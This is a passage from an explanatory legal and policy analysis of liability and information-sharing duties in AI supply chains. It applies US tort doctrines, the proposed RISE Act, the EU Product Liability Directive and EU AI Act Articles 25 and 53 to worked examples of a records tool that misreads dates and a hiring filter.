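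The learned intermediary doctrine applies mainly to prescription drugs and medical devices. A maker that adequately warns the doctor doesn't have to warn the patient, because the doctor chooses the treatment and knows things the maker can't, such as the patient's history and other medicines. A federal appeals court used the phrase "learned intermediary" in Sterling Drug v. Cornish (1966), after the maker's drug chloroquine had damaged a patient's eyesight. The maker lost because it hadn't properly warned the doctors.

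The sophisticated user doctrine removes the duty to warn people who know of a danger or should know of it from their training. In the California Supreme Court's *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician sued over his exposure to a common refrigerant and lost. The test is whether people in the trade generally know of the danger, so a technician who had never learned of it would also lose. Trained users generally learn nothing new from a warning, and the court feared that needless warnings would lead people to ignore all warnings.

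Under the component parts doctrine, a company that supplies a part for someone else's product is liable only if the part itself was defective and caused the injury, or if the company helped integrate the part and the integration created the defect. The California Supreme Court explained in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016) that part makers can't reasonably be expected to monitor every product that might contain their parts. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the leading California case, the makers of pumps and valves on a Navy ship were not liable for harm to a sailor from asbestos in other companies' materials.

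The bulk supplier doctrine extends this idea to raw materials. In Artiglio v. General Electric (1998), women with breast implants sued a company that had sold silicone to the manufacturers. The supplier won because silicone wasn't inherently dangerous, the buyers were sophisticated, they substantially changed the silicone, and the supplier had little role in designing the implants. Without this rule, a seller of silicone or sand would need expertise in many products it doesn't make.

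### Applying the doctrines to an AI supply chain

The table applies each doctrine to the records software. The clinic isn't normally a supplier, so it appears mostly as the party the others want to rely on.

| Doctrine | Model company (developer) | Vendor (integrator) | Clinic (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned intermediary | Can rely on the doctor only if its warning gets that far | Best placed to use it, by warning doctors to check the original record | Employs the intermediary, and must give the doctor time to check |
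| Sophisticated user | Need not warn vendors of what all software vendors know | Need not warn doctors of what all doctors know | Should know the general limits of such software |
| Component supplier | Protected if the model is sound and the vendor's design creates the danger | Answers for the finished product | Takes the vendor's place if it builds its own software |
| Bulk supplier | Weak argument, because the developer designs how a model behaves | Doesn't apply to a finished product | Doesn't apply |

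The sophisticated user doctrine gives suppliers only limited protection. Doctors know that AI makes mistakes, but few would know that this model misreads dates in poor scans, or that it sometimes gives a wrong date instead of leaving the field blank.

A general-purpose model, like a raw material, has thousands of uses its supplier can't study. But a model's behaviour depends on how its developer trained it, whereas the court in Webb noted that sand or gravel cannot be defectively designed. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* adds that models are opaque partly because developers prioritise accuracy and efficiency over being able to interpret or predict what a model does.

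*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, draws on the law of components and raw materials to propose factors for courts to weigh. One is the parties' relative expertise. Here the model company knows more about reading scans, and the vendor knows more about medical records. Another is the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient. This resembles the cheapest-avoider rule, applied to when a measure is taken as well as which firm takes it. Courts would also consider where the system is used, whether the supplier should have foreseen that use and its risks, and how much each party contributed to the harm. A misread date matters far more in a drug record than on an invoice, and a company selling a document-reading model can easily foresee its use in medicine.

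These factors can favour different parties. For example, the model company might be able to fix the fault at the lowest cost, while only the vendor knew that doctors relied on the dates. A court would then have to decide which factor mattered more, so the list is more useful for finding the relevant facts than for predicting who will win.

### When reliance on the buyer fails

In AI supply chains, the expert buyer and the person at risk are usually different people. Webb dealt with this situation under a related rule, the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, which courts in Florida and Texas have also called "learned intermediary". A supplier can satisfy its duty to warn by adequately warning the buyer, or by selling to a sufficiently sophisticated one, but it must also reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. Courts consider how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to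 warn the people at risk, and whether the supplier could have warned them directly.

Special Electric had brokered sales of asbestos to Johns-Manville, which made pipes. William Webb handled the pipes in a warehouse for years without warning, and later developed a fatal cancer. Johns-Manville had known since the 1930s that asbestos was dangerous, and an expert witness knew of no US company that understood it better. But the broker sold crocidolite, the most toxic type, and one of its staff had called it "safer" than other forms. Special Electric lost because, according to HarrisMartin's *Calif. Supreme Court Adopts Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine*, it hadn't established that it "actually and reasonably" relied on Johns-Manville to warn people like Webb. The jury assigned 49 per cent of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18 per cent to Special Electric and the rest to others.

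So the buyer's expertise alone doesn't end the supplier's duty. Suppose the model company warns the records vendor about misread dates, and a month later sees that the vendor's website promises "error-free medication histories". The model company now has reason to think the vendor hasn't passed the warning on. Mittal (2017) points out that the supplier has to prove this defence, so the model company would want a record of what it sent and why it expected the vendor to tell doctors.

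The defence fails sooner if the warning was poor. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that these disputes often depend on how visible a warning was, when it appeared and how often, not on whether it was somewhere in the terms of service. *When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026), which discusses AI tools for lawyers that invent facts or citations, argues that a vendor that knows its product's error rate but markets the product as reliable hasn't adequately warned its users. In their view, a lawyer who fails to check the output shares the fault, but the vendor is still at fault too. By that reasoning, the clinic's vendor would still be partly liable even if a careful doctor would have opened the original record.

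A warning about the finished product doesn't excuse a defect in the component. If the model misreads ordinary, clear scans that its developer advertised it could read, the fault is in the model. Mittal explains that the component doctrine also doesn't apply when the supplied product itself causes the injury while someone is using it as intended.

Suppliers that help design the final product also lose protection, and this was tested in one AI case, Garcia v. Character Technologies. A mother sued Google and the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old, who had used the chatbot, died by suicide. Sayidali explains in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* why a federal court in Florida let the claim against Google as a component maker proceed in May 2025. The mother alleged that Google supplied technology and computing infrastructure, and that building its language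 model into the product made the chatbot seem human in a way that made it defective. The court ruled only that these allegations, if true, could support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial established the facts.

Under this exception, a model company risks more liability the more its engineers help a small vendor, even though the vendor may need that help to build a safe product.

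A supplier can have to do more when a danger comes to light after the sale. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites Lance v. Wyeth (2014), a Pennsylvania drug ruling that describes a maker's duty as a continuum from a warning, through a stronger warning, to taking the product off the market. If complaints show that the model misreads one date in three on a common type of hospital form, the original notice about a 3 per cent error rate is outdated, and a better one may not be enough.

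### Where the comparison breaks down

The older doctrines assume that the buyer can examine what it bought. An implant maker can analyse a batch of silicone, and the next batch should match it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* points out that a firm using another company's model is limited in what it can test before launch, and that the model's behaviour can shift quickly with no obvious sign of what changed or why. The records vendor can run sample scans through the model, but it can't inspect the training data or stop the model company from replacing the model overnight. Although the vendor is sophisticated about medical software, it may still know very little about this component.

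The supplier of a physical part gives up control when it ships the part, but a company that runs its AI model on its own servers still controls the model and can often see how customers use it. The company can't plausibly argue that it has no way to monitor use after the sale, though privacy promises may limit what it looks at.

Doctors might not exercise the judgement that justifies the learned intermediary doctrine. AI Standard of Care's *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine and AI Medical Devices* describes systems that give diagnoses directly to patients, and doctors who approve AI recommendations without meaningful review. A doctor prescribing a drug can compare its known side effects with the patient's condition. But a doctor shown a wrong date that looks plausible can check it only by opening the scan, which the software is meant to save her from doing.

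It is uncertain whether US product liability covers AI at all. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. In Garcia, the federal court treated the app's design as a product, but not the content of its conversations. The records vendor could argue that a wrong date is content, and the patient could reply that the software's failure to show the original scan beside the date is a design defect. If product liability didn't apply, the patient could still sue a company for negligence, which would require showing that it had failed to take reasonable care.

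### The RISE Act

Legislators could turn the idea behind the learned intermediary doctrine into a fixed rule for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, is a bill that would do so by protecting developers from civil liability when a "learned professional" uses their AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it on June 12, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)* still listed it in committee in June 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

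Before deployment, the developer would have to publish a model card and a "model specification", and keep both up to date. The specification includes the model's standing instructions, any guiding document used in training, and the instructions to people who rate the model's answers. The developer could remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each removal in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses. The shield would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

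The bill defines a learned professional as someone with a licence or similar authorisation, professional standards, a duty of care to clients and independent judgement. The doctor meets this definition, but the supermarket's recruiter almost certainly doesn't, so the bill wouldn't cover the hiring filter. The bill also defines "developer" broadly enough to include the records vendor, which sells the product under its own name. The vendor would therefore have to publish its own instructions to the model as well as anything the model company had published. By contrast, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) counts a company that integrates a frontier model as a "deployer".

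The RISE Act's immunity would go further than the learned intermediary doctrine. Warning a doctor satisfies a drug maker's duty to warn, but it doesn't excuse a drug that is badly made. The Act would cover errors in general, including false outputs whose harm a reasonable developer could foresee. A developer could describe a fault accurately, leave it in place and still be immune unless its conduct was reckless.

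A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new failure. A late update removes its immunity only when the delay causes harm after the deadline. If the model company discovers on March 1 that its model misreads dates on a common hospital form, it has until March 31. A patient injured on March 20 couldn't sue the company over the missing update, unless the delay was reckless or the case fell under another exception.

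The standard for the model card is partly relative, because the card must match industry standards and be at least as rigorous as the cards of the developer's peers. Large developers averaged only 41 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index, so a card could meet that standard and still leave out the facts a doctor needs.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has taken nearly the opposite approach. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Following a correction in May 2026, it applies to products first marketed on or after December 9, 2026. Earlier products remain under the old law, although a substantial modification can make an old product count as a new one.

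Liability is strict, so an injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings count in this assessment, but according to the EU directive's introductory recitals, they can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

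The patient could claim against both the vendor and the model company. The vendor is liable for its whole product, including any defective component it integrated. The model company is liable if its model was defective and made the vendor's product defective. It has a defence if the fault lies in the vendor's design or in instructions the vendor gave it. When both are liable, the patient can recover full compensation from either, and that company can then seek a contribution from the other. Their contract can't reduce what the patient receives, though a small software supplier can agree with the vendor that the vendor won't seek a contribution from it. The doctor's failure to check the date doesn't reduce what the companies owe the patient either.

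The directive also addresses the patient's lack of information by letting the court order the companies to disclose relevant evidence they hold, once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. This evidence can include a new document compiled from existing records, and the court can require the companies to present the evidence in an understandable form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets.

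The court presumes that a product was defective if the company doesn't disclose what the court orders, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it malfunctioned in an obvious way. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

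Under the directive, a maker that keeps control of a product after selling it also keeps much of its liability. Control includes being able to supply software updates. Makers can usually escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from an update within their control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The model company would be liable for a harmful update it sent out in 2027, even if the model worked perfectly when the vendor bought it.

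A maker can plead ignorance only by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. If the product is still under the maker's control after the sale, knowledge that becomes accessible during that period counts too. Member states can remove this defence for some products.

But the directive has large gaps. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used professionally. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves, so an applicant whom the hiring filter wrongly hides would usually have to rely on other laws. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a vendor that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in it. A clinic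 that only uses the product isn't its manufacturer, so national rules on medical negligence would govern the clinic's own mistakes.

### A disclosure shield or strict liability

Supporters of the RISE Act think that professionals can only use AI responsibly if they know what it does. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, argues that published specifications would let professionals make informed choices about their tools, while they remain responsible for their advice. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* adds that developers who want legal protection would have to publish enough about their AI for users to see what is in it.

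Another argument for the shield is that ordinary liability discourages companies from being candid, since an injured person's lawyer can use a company's own test records against it, as Ramakrishnan observes. If publication brings immunity, the developer has less reason to hide its records.

The objection is that the shield gives developers a reason to disclose limitations but a much weaker one to fix them. It also requires them to document only known limitations and sets no standard for how thoroughly they must test, so a model company that has never tested medical forms may have nothing to disclose about them. The doctor, who knows less about the model than any other party, might have to pay for an error she had no practical way to detect.

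The case for strict liability rests on that imbalance, since the companies know how the product works and can spread the cost of injuries across their customers, while the patient can do neither. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, adds that negligence law may fail to hold a developer liable when its model behaves in a way that current science can't predict or prevent, because the developer didn't neglect any reasonable precaution. Strict liability would still make the developer pay, and might persuade it to release fewer risky models.

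Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent, much as it is negligent to sell a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. He also warns that strict liability could suppress useful products, because developers would pay for the harm but wouldn't receive all the benefit. This objection applies less to the EU rule, which covers only defective products and not every injury that involves AI.

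His more difficult objection is that strict liability can make evidence even more damaging to whoever holds it. A developer that must pay whenever someone proves its model caused an injury has a reason to make such proof hard to find. For example, it might let people download the model instead of using it through an online service that keeps logs. Under negligence law, choosing the riskier kind of release without a good reason could itself count against the developer, but under strict liability it would not.

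Some invented figures show what the EU's rules on evidence could change. Suppose the model company strongly suspects a fault that would cause $3 million of injuries. Testing for it would cost $50,000 and fixing it $1 million. If the company doesn't test, injured patients might prove their case only 20 per cent of the time, so it would expect to pay

0.2 × $3,000,000 = $600,000

which is less than the $1,050,000 for testing and fixing. If presumptions raised the patients' success rate to 40 per cent, the expected cost would be $1,200,000, and the company would save money by testing and fixing the fault. The break-even rate is 35 per cent. Under a disclosure shield the company would expect to pay patients nothing, so it would fix the fault only if leaving it in place would cost more than that in lost sales.

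The presumptions may not raise the rate enough, and the directive is too new for anyone to have measured whether they do. The duty to disclose also covers only evidence a company already has, so a court can't order a company to disclose the results of a test that nobody ran. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone won't make developers investigate their models, and wants regulators or independent experts to check that they do. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) similarly recommends combining product liability with regulation, as the US does for medical products.

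There are other options besides the RISE Act and strict liability. A report that Mozilla commissioned from the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila recommends shared liability for parties at fault, with easier proof and better access to evidence, and stricter rules in some cases. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, so claims outside the product rules are left largely to national law. Ramakrishnan notes that another US Senate bill from 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers under product liability principles.

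A disclosure shield would be easier to defend if it stayed closer to the learned intermediary doctrine. It could protect a developer only against failure-to-warn claims, and only for faults the developer had described precisely enough for a professional to act on. The model company would then benefit from telling doctors exactly when its model misreads dates, but would still be liable if it could reasonably have fixed the fault and chose not to.

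## Obtaining information that suppliers do not publish

Even a good public document leaves out facts that a particular customer needs. The model company's figures on misread dates come from invoices and letters, so the vendor of the hiring filter may want to ask whether the company has also tested the model on CVs. In the EU, the vendor now has some legal right to an answer. The extent of that right depends on whether the vendor bought a model or a finished system, on the date, and on the terms of its contract.

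### What EU law makes suppliers share

The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the amended text of Article 25(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires an AI system's original provider to cooperate closely with a company that takes over the system and becomes its provider for a high-risk use. A company might do this by turning a general office assistant into a tool that ranks job applicants. In July 2026 the EU specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documents good enough to assess compliance, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing and validation.

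The wording of Article 25(2) fits the question about misread dates better than any other in the Act, but it doesn't help the vendor, because it covers AI systems and the model company supplied only a model. It would help the supermarket chain if the chain had bought a general office assistant and used it to score applications. The chain would then be the new provider, and the assistant's maker would have to tell the chain about the failures the maker knew of.

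The vendor has to rely on Article 25(4) instead. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The July amendment explicitly added AI models to this list. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Act leaves the details to the two companies, so a vendor that doesn't negotiate specific terms may get only vague information.

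Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, makers of general-purpose models must provide information about their models to any company that intends to build one into an AI system, whether or not a contract requires them to. The information must give that company "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enable it to comply with the EU AI Act, and include at least the items in Annex XII.

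Those items are fairly basic. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII*, a copy of the official text, lists the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, size, licence, input and output formats, and technical requirements. It also covers the type and origin of the data and how the developer prepared it. It does not list error rates or known failures. A developer that supplies only these items could still breach Article 53, which separately requires it to give a good understanding of the model's limitations. But the vendor would have to argue that such an understanding includes the error rate for dates.

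Article 53 also requires the developer to record how it tested the model and what the results were, and to give that record to the authorities on request. The figure the vendor wants may therefore be in a file that the developer must keep but isn't clearly required to share with customers.

These rules fit open-source models poorly. The documentation duties in Article 53 don't apply to a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model is among the most powerful. Article 25(4) exempts open-source tools from its requirement for a written agreement, but not open-source general-purpose models. A vendor that downloads such a model may therefore get no documents under Article 53, yet will need a written agreement with a developer it has never contacted.

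### Which duties apply now

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the main dates.

| Duty | Who must inform whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XII | Model maker informs companies that build on the model | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Article 25(2) and 25(4), for listed areas such as hiring | Original provider or supplier informs the high-risk provider | December 2, 2027 |
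| Article 25(2) and 25(4), for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Original provider or supplier informs the high-risk provider | August 2, 2028 |

Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with Article 53. So the vendor can now use Article 53 against the maker of a newer model, but can't yet use Article 25 against anyone.

Some products will escape Article 25 for longer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, exempts systems already on the market on the starting date from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. According to an introductory recital, the exemption also covers later copies of the same product. A vendor that first sells its filter in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new customers for years without the written agreement. Replacing the model inside the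 filter would arguably be a significant change, which gives the vendor a reason to delay an upgrade that might read dates better. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

The amendment also made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). This gives suppliers a reason to take the agreement seriously, but neither side can yet be sure what it must contain. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model terms, and Schnurr reports that it has been developing guidelines on how these rules work in practice.

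### The Model Documentation Form

Developers can show that they comply with Article 53 by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, developers that sign the code promise to record at least the information in the standard *Model Documentation Form*. The form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers such as the vendor. Developers must make the vendor's items available without waiting for a request. They provide the authorities' items only when the AI Office requests them and gives a legal basis and purpose.

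| Subject | Goes to companies that build on the model | Goes only to authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, versions, release dates, any earlier model it derives from | Proof that the model is authentic |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable or unsuitable types of system | Nothing further |
| Design | General architecture, approximate size, types and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Exact size, main design choices and assumptions |
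| Integration | Technical means, hardware and software needed | Nothing further |
| Training | Nothing | Main steps, reasons for design choices, time, computing power, energy |
| Data | Type, broad origin, how the developer cleaned and processed it | How the developer obtained and chose it, amount, subjects, regions and languages, checks for bias and unsuitable sources |

No field for either audience covers test results, error rates or known failures. Dividing the data items between the two audiences also causes trouble for the vendor of a hiring product. The vendor may learn that the training text came from the web, but not how much of it was in German or what the developer did about bias. Both facts would help the vendor decide which applicants to include in its tests. The authorities can obtain these facts, but they don't test the vendor's filter before each sale.

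Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, compares the Act's documentation with model cards and concludes that standardising it ensures integrators get the information they need. That seems too optimistic, because the model cards he describes include known failure modes and performance figures for different groups, and the documentation form includes neither. He does recognise that the arrangement depends heavily on how complete the developer's documents are, and that integrators may need to ask for more.

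Under the Code, downstream companies can request information that suppliers do not publish. Signatories must publish contact details for these requests and, except in unusual circumstances, respond within 14 days with any additional information a downstream company needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. They can still protect trade secrets. They must also keep old versions of the documents for ten years after the model's release. If an applicant complains in December about a score from October, the vendor can ask for the documents that described the model used in October.

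A narrow question will probably work best, such as "What share of dates did version 4.2 misread in photographed documents, and how many did you test?" If the developer doesn't answer, Article 89 of the Act lets the vendor complain to the AI Office. The supermarket chain has no such right because it doesn't build on the model, so it has to send its questions through the vendor. If the developer never ran the test, the vendor's right to information will get it only the answer "not tested".

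### Three kinds of supply chain

A written agreement is fairly simple when the vendor buys directly from the model company, but many products have a longer supply chain. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines three of these harder cases. Daniel Schnurr is a professor of information systems, and the paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. CERRE discloses that the paper's series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and says they bear no responsibility for the contents. Some of the recommendations would limit suppliers' duties, which would benefit a company like Microsoft that sells AI services to other businesses. Schnurr reasons from the law and simplified scenarios, and has no data on how suppliers respond to requests.

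In Schnurr's Scenario A, a high-risk product is built on a general-purpose system that uses another company's model. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, has used OpenAI's GPT models. If the vendor built its hiring filter on such an assistant, it would have a contract with the assistant's maker but perhaps none with the model company. The assistant's maker might not have full information about the model either.

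Scenario B adds a cloud company that rents out access to other companies' models. The vendor has a contract with the cloud company, but may not have one with the model's developer or whoever collected the CVs used for fine-tuning. The product may also look up documents while it runs. Some of these inputs rarely change, such as the CVs if the vendor fine-tunes the model only once. Information about others, such as a database of job descriptions, goes out of date much faster because they may change every day.

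Scenario C involves AI agents, and Schnurr's example is a financial adviser made up of separate agents for data analysis, trading analysis, trade execution and risk assessment, each with its own model. Testing the models separately may miss behaviour that emerges when the agents work together. Agents also call outside services while they work. A hiring agent might use a search engine to check whether an applicant's former employer exists. The search company wouldn't know its service was part of a hiring system, and it is hard to see when the agent's vendor could have signed an agreement with it. Free web services don't usually qualify for the open-source exemption, so Schnurr treats their position under Article 25(4) as an open question.

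Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what model makers, system makers and deployers know, and that duties to disclose don't adequately deal with responsibility split among so many parties. That fits the hiring agent, since even complete documents from every supplier wouldn't show what the agent will do with a search result, so somebody has to test the whole agent.

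### Direct requests or a chain of them

Schnurr compares two ways that information could reach the company responsible for a high-risk product. In a bilateral arrangement, every supplier deals directly with that company. In a sequential or chain-based arrangement, each company gets information from its direct suppliers and passes it on.

The wording of Article 25(4) favours the bilateral route, since it mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers. But the vendor can't sign an agreement with a company it doesn't know exists. Schnurr also finds some support for a chain in Recital 88 of the Act, which refers to inputs that the provider has itself incorporated into the system. He recommends the chain because it follows existing contracts and uses what each company knows about its own suppliers.

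It also needs far fewer agreements. Suppose 100 vendors build on the same office assistant, and the assistant's maker has nine suppliers of its own. If every vendor needed an agreement with all ten companies, there would be

100 × 10 = 1,000 agreements

but if each company dealt only with its direct suppliers, there would be

100 + 9 = 109

However, information can get lost or delayed as it passes from one company to the next. If each company passes on nine warnings out of ten, a warning that has to pass through three companies arrives about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). If each takes 14 days to deal with a question, the answer takes six weeks, and the supermarket's hiring campaign may be over by then.

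The more serious weakness is that no one is clearly required to pass information duties down the chain of contracts. Schnurr would apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider about that system. Other suppliers would owe information only if their contracts with their own customers required it. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides little detail on this part of the chain and wants regulators to clarify it. Unless they do, one missing clause in the contract between the cloud company and an image-reading service could leave the vendor unable to find out how that service handles blurred photographs.

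Article 53 partly solves this for general-purpose models, because their makers must inform companies that build on them even if a cloud company is between them. The vendor should use the supply chain for routine information and a direct contact at the model company for urgent faults. For specialised data and image-reading services, it can use only the supply chain.

### Who starts the exchange and who sees the answer

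A supplier can send information unprompted, or the customer can ask for it. Schnurr, following a white paper by Allison and colleagues, calls these "push" and "pull". Push suits facts that the customer doesn't know exist. For example, a customer who doesn't know that version 4.3 is running won't ask about a new fault in it. Pull suits questions that arise from the customer's own work and that the supplier couldn't have guessed, such as why the model left so many dates blank on one type of certificate.

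Push messages require the supplier to keep a current list of everyone who needs them. They can also become so frequent that the vendor stops reading them. The vendor could avoid this by agreeing with the supplier on which changes need a message, such as any that moves the error rate by more than one percentage point.

Schnurr also matches three channels to how sensitive the information is:

| Channel | What it suits | In the hiring case |
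|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | General facts that are neither sensitive nor specific to one customer | The model's purpose, main functions and version number |
| Bilateral exchange | Moderately sensitive facts, or facts about one customer's use | Error rates and test methods, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Regulator or trusted third party | Highly sensitive facts | Sources of training data, internal procedures, unfixed security weaknesses |

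In the last channel, the vendor may never see the information. An independent firm might examine the model company's records and confirm that it took suitable precautions. Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) doesn't provide for this on its own, because it requires the supplier to help the high-risk provider directly. The two companies could agree in their contract to use a private third party. Sending the information to a regulator instead of to the vendor would be a bigger change and would need official guidance.

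Relying on an auditor works much better for some facts than for others. An auditor can tell the vendor that the model company obtained its data lawfully, and the vendor doesn't need to know more. But if the auditor says only that it checked the model's accuracy and found it adequate, the vendor has no error rate to compare with its own results, and the recruiter doesn't know what to look for. Parties further down the chain should receive the facts they have to act on, even if the supporting evidence stays with the auditor.

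### Which requests a supplier has to answer

Suppliers worry about getting hundreds of long questionnaires, many of which include questions that have little to do with the product. Schnurr responds that a request is legitimate only if the information is necessary for a specific duty the customer has under the Act and the request doesn't demand more than the state of the art supports. He would also let customers ask for more information about inputs that have a greater effect on the finished system's risks. At a minimum, the supplier should provide any information relevant to compliance that the customer "cannot reasonably obtain by its own means".

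Applied to questions from the hiring vendor, the test might give these results:

| Request | Duty it serves | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model misread dates in poor scans? | Accuracy, Article 15 | Supplier should answer |
| What problems with scanned documents do you know about? | Risk management, Article 9 | Supplier should answer |
| What bias checks did you run on the training data? | Data governance, Article 10 | Supplier should give a summary |
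| Please send every document in the training data | Data governance, Article 10 | Supplier can refuse, since a description would do |
| How much electricity did training use? | None for this product | Supplier can refuse |

The test protects suppliers from unfocused requests and keeps serious customers from having to wait behind frivolous ones. But a vendor that has never heard of misread dates can't link them to Article 15. It can only ask broadly about known problems, and a reluctant supplier could dismiss that question as speculative. Suppliers should therefore disclose known failures without being asked.

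The sliding scale has a similar difficulty, because it may not be clear how much an input affects the product's risks until the supplier has answered. A model that left some dates blank looked harmless until the vendor's formula began deducting points for gaps. When an input's importance is uncertain, it would be reasonable to let the customer ask a few preliminary questions before the supplier can demand a detailed justification.

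The supplier will also be the first to judge whether a request is legitimate, and it has an interest in refusing. Schnurr wants official guidance with examples of requests that are clearly outside the duty. Until that exists, the contract should require the supplier to explain any refusal in writing.

### A checklist for the contract

Schnurr lists what suppliers may need to share for each of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The checklist below turns his lists into contract clauses and adds a few that follow from the problems above, using the agreement between the vendor and the model company as an example.

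| Clause | What the parties should agree | Main duty it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The supplier knows that the product screens job applicants and accepts this | Risk management (Article 9) |
| Known risks | Which faults the supplier has found, what triggers them, what it has done about them | Risk management (Article 9) |
| Test results | Average performance, how it varies, test methods and what remains untested | Accuracy (Article 15) |
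| Data | Type and content, quality checks, gaps and bias results, separately for training, validation and testing | Data governance (Article 10) |
| Access | A test account for the exact version in use, with enough capacity for a full test | Accuracy (Article 15) |
| Changes | Notice before an update, and how long the old version stays available | Monitoring after sale (Article 72) |
| Logs | What the supplier records, for how long, and when the customer can see it | Record-keeping (Article 12) |
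| Questions | A named contact, a deadline, and written reasons for any refusal | All of these |
| Suppliers' suppliers | The supplier will get matching promises from the companies it buys from | All of these |
| Passing it on | Which facts the customer may share with deployers, auditors and regulators | Instructions to deployers (Article 13) |
| No answer | What the customer may do if the supplier can't or won't provide a fact | All of these |

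The parties also need a faster procedure for reporting serious incidents to each other, because the supermarket may notice a fault before the model company does.

The notice period should depend on how long the customer needs. If the vendor takes three weeks to repeat its tests on CVs and the supermarket takes another week to adjust its cut-off, they need at least four weeks' notice, with the old version still running in the meantime. If a security fix has to go out sooner, the supplier can say what it changed and the vendor can run a short test the same day.

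Schnurr points out that when a product uses a model over the internet, the product's provider typically can't see the logs kept at the model's end. It is much easier to negotiate access to these logs before signing a contract than after an applicant has complained.

The clause that lets the vendor pass information on prevents the common mistake of signing a confidentiality agreement that covers everything the model company sends. The model company may ask for such an agreement to protect its test results. If the vendor signs it, the vendor will know that the model misreads one date in nine in poor scans but won't be free to tell the supermarket. The agreement should exempt the facts that the supermarket needs to act on.

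A small vendor may get none of this, because large suppliers sell on standard terms. Schnurr expects some help from the market, since companies that must comply with the Act will prefer suppliers that support them. But he accepts that differences in power and knowledge may prevent a fair agreement, and that voluntary cooperation can fail just when something has gone wrong. The AI Office's model terms would be voluntary, but they could still help, because a vendor with six employees that can't write its own contract for a large developer could ask why the developer won't accept the Commission's.

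If the supplier still refuses, the vendor can test for the fault itself, buy from someone else, or tell the supermarket not to use the filter for photographed CVs.

### The trade-secret objection

Suppliers mainly object that answering these questions would expose their trade secrets. The law gives them some support, since Articles 53 and 25(5) both protect intellectual property and confidential business information. However, Article 25(5) refers to paragraphs 2 and 3 but not to the written agreement in paragraph 4. The omission may be a drafting error, and Schnurr cites Recital 88 for the view that the agreement shouldn't compromise trade secrets either.

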